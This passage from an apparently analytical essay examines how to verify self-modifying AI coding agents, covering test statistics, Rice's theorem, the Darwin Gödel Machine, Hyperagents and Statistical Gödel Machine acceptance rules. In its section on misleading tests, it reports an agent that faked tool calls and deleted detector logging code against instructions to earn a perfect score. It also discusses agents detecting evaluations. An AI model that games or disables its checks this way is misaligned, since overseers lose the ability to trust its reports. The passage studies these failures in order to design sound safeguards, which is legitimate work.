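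$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n independent runs can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Every accepted edit creates a different program, so testing 100 accepted versions this way takes about 3 million runs. For 95 per cent confidence in all 100 results together, the union bound allows each an error chance of 0.05 per cent, which raises the total to about 7.6 million runs.

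*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on a demanding benchmark and $5 on an easier one with a cheaper model. At those prices, 3 million single-task runs would cost $17.5 million on the first benchmark and $250,000 on the second.

The system also has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000 is three times as good as required, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure requires about 47,000 runs.

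Test runs can easily fail to be independent. A team that runs 300 stored bug reports 100 times each has 30,000 runs, but if failures depend mainly on the report, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent runs would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent.

Developers may want to pool results across versions instead of testing each one fully. With 100 versions and 300 clean runs each, they can claim that the average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This doesn't establish that rate for every version, because a version that fails once in 100 runs still has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. The average is enough if failures do little harm and can be reversed, but it is a poor basis for a claim about the database.

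*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing cannot feasibly show that software is reliable enough for uses such as controlling aircraft. A typical target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing for this takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults, but they still require far too much testing at this level. Redundant programs, written separately, help greatly only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment can establish independence at the failure rates that matter.

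Both shortcuts have counterparts in self-modifying systems. Developers may extrapolate from rising benchmark scores, or they may treat a second copy of the language model as an independent reviewer of the edits, even though it probably has the same blind spots as the first.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For an observer with almost no prior information who has seen $n$ clean runs, the chance that the next $n$ will also be clean is about 1 in 2, and the chance that the next $10n$ will be clean is about 1 in 11. Anyone much more confident than this must have had good reasons before testing began.

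A proof can supply such reasons, and some of the later replies build on this. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) starts from a probability that the program has no faults. If that probability is 0.9, then after $n$ clean runs the chance that the next $n$ are also clean is at least 97 per cent, whatever the observer assumes about how often the program would fail if it had faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems with two channels, one complex and one so simple that it may be perfect. The chance that both fail on the same occasion is at most the failure rate of the complex channel times the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

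For the coding agent, the simple channel could be a small program that blocks deletions. Suppose 3,000 clean runs show that the agent attempts a forbidden deletion at most once in 1,000 runs, and a careful proof leaves a 1 per cent chance that the blocking program is faulty. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 clean runs to show by testing alone. The 1 per cent is a judgement, not a measurement. The agent must also have no write access to the blocking program, and someone has to measure the agent's rate of attempts again after every edit.

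### What Rice's theorem rules out

If testing takes too long, one could analyse each candidate's code instead. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits this approach, but people often overstate it. Under the theorem, if a property depends only on what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

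The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes a test file. Take any program $P$, remove its access to files, and then add a final instruction that deletes a test file. The new program deletes a test file if and only if $P$ finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

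The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs that particular programs are safe. For example, if a program has no instruction that can delete or overwrite files, a reader can see from the code that it deletes no tests. People have also completed much harder proofs, such as the machine-checked proof that the code of the operating-system kernel seL4 meets its specification.

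A developer can use a checker that marks each candidate edit "safe" or "unknown", and reject every edit marked "unknown". This rejects some good edits, but the agent can learn to write edits that are easy to check. An assessor should be suspicious of claims that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to verify self-modifying AI, or that a product correctly classifies every possible edit.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

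The Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs, begins with a single agent. This starting agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Its code goes into an archive, which grows as the system runs. In each iteration:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working descendants have the best chance, but every agent short of a perfect score has some.
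2. A separate model, o1, reads the parent's record on a task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, agents that solve over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and rank in the top two get another 140.
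5. Every agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. As of April 2025, the best open-source agent with checked results solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the system's score using o3-mini rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included an editor that replaces single passages and a procedure that makes several attempts and picks the best.

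Zhang, Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The scores are percentages of tasks solved. For Polyglot, they come from the 50-task sample.

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
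| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The system made almost no progress without the archive. When the starting agent made every edit, which removed self-improvement, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Self-improvement in the strict sense therefore accounts for at most 11 of those 30 points.

Even that figure is uncertain. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the two main ablations cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison does not control for spending. The only reported repeats are three runs of the full system on Polyglot, with a mean score of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These do not show how much the SWE-bench or ablation scores would vary from run to run.

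The improvement over the starting agent is much too large to be sampling error, because a score near 50 per cent on 200 tasks is uncertain by about 7 points either way. But the tasks come from only three projects, and 153 of the 200 come from one of them, Django.

Selection also inflated the result on the Polyglot sample. The best agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that the system used to choose it but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, as one would expect after picking the highest of many noisy scores.

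The results of the transfer tests were mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 for the starting agent. It also reached 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which the system had not used to develop it. With two versions of Claude, the best Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but such small differences could easily be noise.

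The agents could not edit the language model, how parents were chosen, how the archive was maintained, the evaluation, or the step in which o1 proposes improvements. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about a system that rewrites its own acceptance rule.

The experiment by Zhang, Hu and colleagues shows that a coding agent can find useful changes to its own tools, at least with the models and tasks tested. It does not support the claim that each change is an improvement. Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, and the line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score. The team found no harmful behaviour in the agents. But with only 80 agents, even if the inspection were perfect and the agents fully independent, this result would only put the rate of harmful agents below about 4 per cent.

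### When the improvement procedure can change too

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made more of the system editable. A hyperagent is one program that both solves tasks and writes modifications, and it can rewrite the code for either. Its first instruction for self-modification is just to modify any part of the code. It cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of iterations, and in the main experiments it also cannot change how parents are chosen.

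The experiments are better designed than the earlier ones because they use five runs per method and separate test tasks. In one domain, the agents predict whether a conference accepted a paper. In the other, they write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The table gives median test scores after 100 iterations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

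| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

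The paper review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the gain in judgement is closer to 0.2. The starting agent scored zero because its answers had the wrong format. One intermediate agent accepted 99 per cent of the papers and was right 49 per cent of the time, so an agent can score about 0.5 by accepting every paper in the correct format.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that hyperagents beat both ablations at p < 0.05, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the five runs form the pairs, the exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if the same method does better in all five. The reported values must then come from a one-sided test or an approximation. The differences are large enough to take seriously, but five runs are too few to support a strong statistical claim. The advantage over the hand-adapted version was not significant in either domain.

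The best evidence that the improvement procedure got better comes from a transfer experiment. Hyperagents from the earlier runs had 50 iterations in a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, with the improvement procedure now frozen. Transferring only the improvement procedure led to a median gain of 0.620, almost as much as the 0.630 from transferring the whole program. Transferring only the task-solving part led to a gain of 0.100, and transferring neither led to no gain.

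In a longer comparison, the advantage mostly disappeared. After 200 iterations with everything in the hyperagent editable, the transferred programs reached 0.640 and programs that started from scratch reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The transferred procedure seems to save time more than it raises the final level. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

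In a further experiment, the system could also edit the rule for choosing parents. Its average score on the two domains was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule. None of the differences was significant.

A much smaller experiment can also be useful if the claim drawn from it is equally modest. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) let language models revise the rule by which six AI evaluators jointly accept or reject six technical proposals. After one revision, the number of accepted proposals rose from two to three. The abstract reports this as a 50 per cent increase but states that the paper does not claim statistical significance, optimality or convergence. The experiment shows only that such a revision is technically possible and that the declared constraints held in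 the one case observed.

### How a test can mislead

A benchmark that determines which edits survive also influences which edits the system makes. In an additional experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from fabricating tool use. The language model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result, including passing tests, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the software log special markers whenever a tool really ran. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call.

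Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, for example by removing invented tool calls from its output. Another reached a perfect score after only two modifications. It had violated explicit instructions by deleting the code that logged the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the invented tool calls continued.

The agents normally could not see the detector's code during self-modification, and they gamed the detector more often when they could. Hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on logs from other code that the agents could edit. Every step from an agent's behaviour to its score has to be part of a protected verification layer, which consists of the evaluator, test data and accounting that the system cannot modify.

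Steering can also happen without sabotage. In the SWE-bench runs, the model that proposed improvements was given the benchmark's private tests for the task in question. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications and found no sign that agents had memorised answers, and the transfer to Polyglot supports this finding. Still, an assessor should not treat a score on those tasks as a result on unseen data.

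Ren and colleagues describe related problems in other fields. Web agents can lose their measured gains when page layouts change, because the test used fixed copies of the pages. In games, strategies can beat each other in a circle, so an agent may keep improving against a fixed set of opponents without getting better overall.

The benchmark may be flawed. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes SWE-bench Verified, the version it used, as a set of tasks that people had checked were all solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems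 in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

The audit implies that at least 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the set, are flawed. An agent that always repairs the bug correctly would score around 84 per cent, unless some of its repairs happened to pass the faulty tests. To score much higher, an agent has to reproduce the incorrect behaviour that the faulty tests require, and a self-modifying system that selects edits by score will favour those that do.

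These faults do not explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, which is far below that ceiling. The starting agent and the best agent used the same language model, so both had the same memory of the problems. But better tools may have helped the model use that memory, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from better debugging.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, 30,000 test runs without a failure put no upper limit on its failure rate in real use. This can happen without anyone intending it. An edit that makes the agent run extra checks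 only in folders that look like the benchmark gets the same score as one that makes it careful everywhere, so the acceptance rule cannot distinguish them.

### Tests worth asking for

- Repeated runs. The developer should run the whole process of self-modification at least five times from the same start, and report every run. A single run shows what can happen but gives no idea of how often.
- Fresh tasks. The final comparison should use tasks that people collected after the last edit and that played no part in choosing it. They should come from many projects, in the proportions expected in use, and look like ordinary work.
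- Deliberate violation of each premise. If the theorem assumes an unchanging mix of bug reports, the tester can switch half of them to another programming language in the middle of a run. If it assumes that the agent cannot reach the training script, someone should give it access in a sealed environment. The aim is to learn how badly and how quickly the conclusion fails.
- Long runs. The adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues simulated seemed to settle long before they became unstable. A run should last several times longer than the planned interval between human reviews, and testers should record internal quantities such as the length of the prompt, the number of tools and the share of old training data. Stronger disturbances can shorten the wait, as they did for those controllers, but nobody has established by how much for coding agents.
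- A frozen control. A copy of the first version should work on the same tasks in the same weeks, without modifying itself. Otherwise easier bug reports or an update to the language model can pass for self-improvement. The copy also needs the same budget. If the modified agent makes several attempts at each bug and submits the best, the frozen one should be allowed as many.

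## Accepting modifications one at a time on statistical evidence

A developer can test each candidate version when it appears, though not before. The candidate replaces the current version only if it does better on fresh evidence. The error levels of all the tests must add up to no more than a fixed budget. Like a proof by induction, this gives a guarantee about the whole series of edits, but each step relies on a measurement instead of a proof.

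### Gradual deterioration in medical software

Suppose a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans is right in 90 per cent of cases, and an update passes if it is at most 1 percentage point worse than the version in use. Some tolerance is reasonable, because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal. But ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass, and the program would then be right in only 81 per cent of cases. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. Comparing each update with the original version as well, under the same limit, would stop the second update, which would be 1.8 points worse than the original.

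A rule that demands a real improvement does not eliminate bio-creep, because some useless or harmful updates pass by luck, and these errors add up over many updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; journal version 2021) reports simulations of such approval rules, not tests on devices in hospitals. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that had no guarantee on their error rate. Two policies that limited bad approvals kept it under control and still approved most of the useful updates.

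In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting device manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance, by describing the types of change they planned and the procedure for keeping the device safe and effective afterwards. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 under the name "predetermined change control plan", and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

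Such a plan fixes the acceptance rule before the candidate updates exist, and a self-modifying system needs the same. But testing each update separately does not limit the total number of wrong approvals over the life of the device, so an assessor should look for a limit on that total. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the usual procedures for controlling this total require i.i.d. data over the entire period. That assumption would fail if, for example, a hospital bought a new scanner.

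### Dividing the error budget

Developers can divide the error budget equally only if they know the number of tests in advance. An agent that modifies itself indefinitely needs levels that shrink fast enough for an endless series to have a finite sum. One choice for the $k$-th test is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the budget. Since $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, neighbouring terms cancel and the whole series adds up to $\delta$. With a budget of 0.05 the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The first ten tests use 91 per cent of the budget.

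A small error in the schedule can break the guarantee. Sengupta points out that the natural-looking levels $\delta/(2k\ln^2(k+1))$ add up to about $1.69\,\delta$, so a nominal budget of 5 per cent would actually be 8.5 per cent. Replacing the 2 in the denominator with 3.39 corrects this.

Some procedures give a weaker guarantee by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong acceptances among all acceptances. At a rate of 5 per cent, an agent that has accepted 200 edits might well have accepted ten bad ones. That may be tolerable for edits to a search tool, but not for edits that could delete a customer's database.

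### Looking at the results early

Testers want to stop early when a candidate is clearly good or clearly bad. An ordinary significance test does not allow this, because each look at the data is another opportunity to get a significant result by chance. With ten equally spaced looks, a two-sided test at a nominal 5 per cent level gives a false alarm about 19 per cent of the time.

A test that stays valid under repeated inspection can take the form of a bet. Let $X_i$ be +1 if the candidate does better on the $i$-th bug report and −1 if the incumbent does. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed share $\lambda$ of it on the candidate each time:

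$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The tester can therefore check after every report and accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.025, the target is 40. With a stake of 0.2, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8, so 21 wins in a row would be enough.

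The tester has to choose the stake without knowing the results it will apply to, and a poor choice can hide a real improvement. A candidate that wins 55 per cent of the comparisons is better than the incumbent, but with a stake of 0.2 the logarithm of the wealth falls slightly on average. The candidate may still pass if it is lucky early on. With a stake of 0.1, the wealth would typically grow by about 0.5 per cent per comparison and reach 40 after about 740 comparisons.

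### How a Statistical Gödel Machine works

The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that it is better. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replaced the proof with a statistical test. In the current version of their paper, a Statistical Gödel Machine goes through five steps for each candidate:

1. Propose. Any method may produce the candidate, and it may use everything that happened earlier. A cheap screening test can weed out weak candidates.
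2. Freeze. The candidate, the incumbent, the measure of performance and the test can no longer change.
3. Reserve. The system sets aside the error level $\alpha_k$ for this test.
4. Test. Both versions work on the same fresh cases.
5. Commit or retain. The candidate takes over if it passes. Otherwise the incumbent stays, and the reserved level is gone.

Let $\mu_k$ be the candidate's true average gain over the incumbent. The main theorem is

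$$P(\text{the system ever accepts a candidate with } \mu_k \le 0) \le \delta.$$

It has four premises:

- The developers or the software complete the freeze before any of the new evidence arrives.
- Whatever happened earlier, the test accepts a candidate that is no better with probability at most $\alpha_k$.
- The levels add up to at most $\delta$ in every possible course of events, and failed tests count.
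- The system cannot modify the protected verification layer.

The chance of a wrong acceptance at step $k$ is at most the average of $\alpha_k$ over all possible histories. By the union bound, the chance of any wrong acceptance is therefore at most $\delta$, even though each edit builds on the last. If the measure of performance also stays the same, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the incumbent's true performance never falls.

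The last premise causes most of the difficulty. The agent that deleted the logging code in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment would have passed such tests no matter how many were run. A coding agent with write access to the file that stores $k$ could also reset the count to 1 and restore its full budget.

Wu and colleagues prove that the fresh cases can come from a fixed pool of bug reports if the software draws them at random, with replacement, after every freeze. The guarantee then covers only average performance on that pool. An agent that gradually memorized 200 stored reports could keep passing valid tests without getting any better at handling new bugs.

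### How much evidence a small gain needs

For a true gain $g$ and a chance $\beta$ of missing it, this number of paired cases is sufficient under Hoeffding's inequality:

$$n = \frac{2}{g^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

A candidate that repairs 2 per cent more of all bugs than the incumbent has $g = 0.02$. To accept it with 80 per cent probability under a total budget of 0.05, the first test needs about 51,000 pairs and the tenth about 82,000. Each pair takes two agent runs. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, the first test would cost about $600,000 on the harder benchmark and about $8,500 on the easier one.

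The formula allows for the worst case, in which the two versions give different results on almost every report. Real edits usually change few results. If the candidate alone succeeds on 6 per cent of the reports and the incumbent alone on 4 per cent, the gain is again 0.02, but a test that counts only the reports on which one version succeeds and the other fails needs about 2,000 pairs at the first level and 4,300 at the tenth, by a standard approximation. Wu and colleagues allow such a test if the sample size is fixed in advance. For the coding agent, it could turn an impractical rule into one that a company might run every week.

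### What the experiments measured

In Wu and colleagues' main numerical experiment, the system estimated the integrals of 36 known functions by dividing each interval into smaller ones. It could modify itself only by switching among seven settings for the number of divisions. Because the exact answers were known, the researchers could tell whether each accepted change was actually an improvement.

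At an error tolerance of 0.001, 76.5 per cent of 2,000 simulated histories contained a false acceptance when candidates took over after screening alone. The full procedure had no false acceptances but used about 8.9 times as much evidence. By the rule of three, its true rate is below about 0.15 per cent for this task. A simpler policy, which confirmed each candidate on fresh data without dividing up a total budget, also had none, so the experiment shows that fresh confirmation helps but doesn't show that dividing up a budget does.

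The budget did make a difference in a second simulation, which had 40 rounds per history and drew each candidate's true gain at random. The largest possible gain was 0.25 in some runs and 0.10 in others.

| Largest gain | Level of the tests | Histories with a false acceptance | Good edits accepted per history | Total true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% for each test | 3.95% | 5.4 | 1.30 |
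| 0.25 | 5% for all tests together | 0.15% | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% for each test | 3.95% | 1.3 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | 5% for all tests together | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.031 |

The budget prevented little of the progress when the gains were large, but three quarters of it when they were small. It also protected against less than the third column suggests, because nearly all the false acceptances were edits with no effect. Harmful edits were accepted in at most 0.05 per cent of histories.

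Fewer than 5 per cent of histories contained a false acceptance, even though each history had 40 rounds tested at 5 per cent each. Only about four useless candidates per history got through the screening, and the betting test accepted each of them with a probability of about 1 per cent, well below its nominal 5 per cent. But at the same rate, about 63 per cent of histories would contain a false acceptance after 1,000 rounds.

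Wu and colleagues also used calculations to explain why weak edits fail. Each confirmation used at most 512 observations. An edit with a true gain of 0.10 that had reached the tenth confirmation had a 4.6 per cent chance of passing it. In their model, no test with the same significance level and number of observations could raise this above 14.6 per cent, so more data would help more than a better test.

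They also prove that under such a cap on observations, the simulated system will almost surely stop accepting edits eventually. Their upper bound on the expected number of acceptances is $2^{512}\delta$, roughly $10^{153}$, which is too large to help predict when the system will stop.

The current version also includes a run with a real neural network on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The plan allowed only two attempts. The system accepted the first candidate network, then kept the network already in use on the second attempt. This shows that the procedure can control which network is in use, but two decisions cannot show how often it errs, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that they do. The guarantee in this run covers only the fixed pool of images from which the software drew its test cases.

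### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, made broader claims. It reported "certified" gains in image recognition and in a simulated moon landing, and called the method the first statistical safety layer for systems that rewrite themselves. The current version no longer counts several of these gains as certified.

One comparison used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. A change in one training setting raised accuracy by an average of 2.35 percentage points over 25 pairs of training runs. The first version gave a lower confidence limit of +0.03 and accepted the change. The current version gives a limit of −79.66 for the same comparison. The difference between two accuracies can range from −100 to +100 points, and with only 25 pairs the bound includes a margin of about 82 points for that range alone. The earlier figure must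 have relied on a much narrower range or a different test.

The improvement was very probably real. Accuracy varied so little between training runs that the average gain was more than ten standard errors above zero. The published test did not certify the improvement, but a valid test that assumed less about the range, or a justified limit on the differences, might have made that possible.

The moon-landing result had a similar fault. The first version assumed that no difference in score would exceed 600 points, although its appendix listed one of 1,345. In the current version, the lower limits on the raw scores stay below zero for all 19 pairs.

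One of the proofs also had a gap. The first version's default test carried the tester's wealth over from one candidate to the next. With a budget of 0.1, the target is 10. If a good first candidate raised the wealth to 12, the second candidate would start at 12. If the second candidate's results then reduced the wealth by a tenth, to 10.8, it would still be above the target, and the rule as printed would accept that candidate even though its results counted against it. The theorem held only if no earlier candidate had been an improvement. In the current version's calculations, the wealth starts at 1 for every test.

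The first version also promoted a schedule that spends the budget only when a candidate reaches confirmation. In the demonstration, the researchers added 4 points to the candidate's measured accuracy, and the new schedule detected the gain while an older one did not. The two schedules had sent candidates to confirmation in different rounds, so the comparison did not isolate the schedule's effect. The current version describes the schedule as optional, with no general advantage, and reports that conventional error spending gives identical results in its simulations.

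These revisions make the current paper more credible, but a developer may still cite the old version. An assessor should ask which version a claim relies on and whether the latest one still contains the result.

### Gains on failed tasks and losses elsewhere

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, deal with edits that repair old failures and break things that used to work. "Harness" is their word for the scaffold, and the language model stays fixed. They split the change in performance into two parts. Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate, $L$ the gain on tasks where it failed, weighted by how common they are, and $D$ the average size of the change on tasks where it succeeded. Then

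$$\text{total gain} \ge L - (1-Z)D.$$

Their rule therefore requires that the gain on failed tasks be large enough and that the change on retained tasks stay below a limit $d$. If the coding agent fails on 40 per cent of its tasks and a candidate succeeds 20 percentage points more often on those, $L$ is 0.08. With $d = 0.05$, the possible loss on the retained tasks is at most 0.03, so the total gain is at least 0.05.

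In practice both quantities are estimates, and the rule subtracts their possible errors before accepting an edit. Cai and colleagues call this Two-Gate validation, though neither gate limits capacity. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to 5 per cent, then with probability at least 95 per cent the total gain is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed for each accepted edit. The evaluator needs new reference data after each acceptance because the new incumbent fails on different tasks.

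The rule has a ceiling. With scores between 0 and 1, an agent whose expected score is $J$ can gain at most $1-J$. That has to cover the full allowed loss on retained tasks and the total measurement error $\varepsilon$, so the rule can accept an improvement only if

$$J < 1-(1-Z)d-\varepsilon.$$

With a failure rate of 0.05, an allowed change of 0.05 and a total error of 0.03, the limit is about 0.92. If every task scores either 0 or 1, an agent that fails on 5 per cent of tasks scores 0.95, which is above the limit. The rule could therefore never certify an improvement to that agent, even if an edit fixed every remaining failure and caused no new ones.

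Cai and colleagues show that this ceiling comes from the rule rather than the agent. A second rule deducts the candidate's measured losses instead of the largest allowed loss, so it can accept improvements above the ceiling. Measurement error still limits this second rule. With the same total error of 0.03, it would reject a candidate that repaired half of the remaining failures without any losses, because the gain would be only 0.025.

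They also prove that evaluation requires more runs as the agent approaches a perfect score. If $u$ is the remaining gap, any reliable procedure needs at least $Z/(10u)$ candidate runs on average in the worst case. With a failure rate of $Z = 0.05$ and a gap of $u = 0.01$, the bound is half a run, so it shows how the requirement grows but is useless for planning. Their own construction needs three sample sizes that each grow as $1/u^2$, so halving the gap quadruples each one.

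The paper's experiment shows one way to find out why progress has stalled. A language model wrote 288 candidate edits to a program that solves data-science exercises in Python, and two passed validation. On separate tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of the candidates appeared to meet the targets, depending on how the model had produced them, although the uncertainty ranged from 3 to 65 per cent. The bottleneck was therefore probably the validation set of 48 tasks rather than a lack of good edits. One candidate had an estimated gain of 0.146 on failed tasks but was rejected because its lower limit of 0.038 was below the target of 0.05. Repeated runs on the separate tasks later supported a gain of at least 0.055.

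None of this tests the guarantee for a series of accepted edits. With only two acceptances in total, the experiment gives almost no evidence of how often the rule accepts a bad edit. Its targets also do not meet the theorem's condition for a sure improvement. They required a gain of at least 0.05 on failed tasks but allowed a change of 0.50 on the others. By the inequality above, these targets guarantee an overall gain only if the incumbent fails on more than 90 per cent of tasks.

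### Did the experiment run the acceptance rule?

A paper can present a sound acceptance rule alongside encouraging measurements that are unrelated to it, as Sengupta's July 2026 paper on the SEA architecture does. SEA's rule for certified edits builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. The current agent and the candidate work on the same tasks with matching random seeds. The rule computes a lower confidence limit on the candidate's gain, then subtracts a correction for how an edit changes the agent's own data, the effect that performative prediction describes.

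The rule admits the candidate if the result is at or above a small negative tolerance. A nonzero tolerance lets in slight deteriorations, so bio-creep is possible again. The correction also depends on a sensitivity that the developer must supply. Sengupta says that the components have published guarantees but that nobody has proved the combination safe.

Sengupta compared the full system with a control that had the same scaffolding but none of the algorithms, running each configuration once on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the control solved 29 tasks and the full system solved 34. With GLM 5.2, the control solved 24 and the full system solved 28.

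The full system ran without the rule for certified edits. A round with the rule took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for everything else. The agent's software could still change in these runs, through a growing library of action sequences and a set of repair steps, but these had their own acceptance criteria. The gains of 5 and 4 tasks are therefore not evidence for the rule.

Sengupta ran the rule separately. The rule accepted no edits, so the agent stayed in the control configuration throughout, but it solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in the control run. Sengupta rightly attributes this difference to chance, which could also explain the full system's smaller gains. With GPT-5.5, every configuration solved 17 of the tasks and none solved another 10, which leaves 25 that some configurations solved and others didn't. If each of these 25 were a coin toss, the difference between two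 runs of an identical agent would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks.

An assessor can usually tell whether an experiment ran the relevant component by reading the list of settings and the event log. For an acceptance rule, the log should record, for every test, the candidate and incumbent that the developers froze, the error level they reserved, the paired results, the decision, and the version that ran next. The number of accepted edits also matters, because a rule that accepted none satisfies its theorem trivially, as a Gödel machine does if it never finds a proof. The safety record is then that of an unmodified agent.

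If a component was left out because 90 minutes a round was too long for an experiment with 52 tasks, the assessor should also ask whether the developer will use the rule daily.

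## Deciding how much weight an untested bound can carry

People often have to decide whether to run a self-modifying system before anyone has tested all the premises of its guarantee. Suppose the coding agent's developers have proved that the chance of a customer's database being destroyed is at most one in a million per year. The theorem applies only if its premises hold, so the customer's actual risk also depends on how likely the premises are to fail and what happens if they do.

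### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle accelerators. They point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound}).$$

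For the coding agent, "sound" means that the proof is correct and the premises hold for this system. Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent confident of that, and estimates the yearly risk at 1 per cent otherwise. Then

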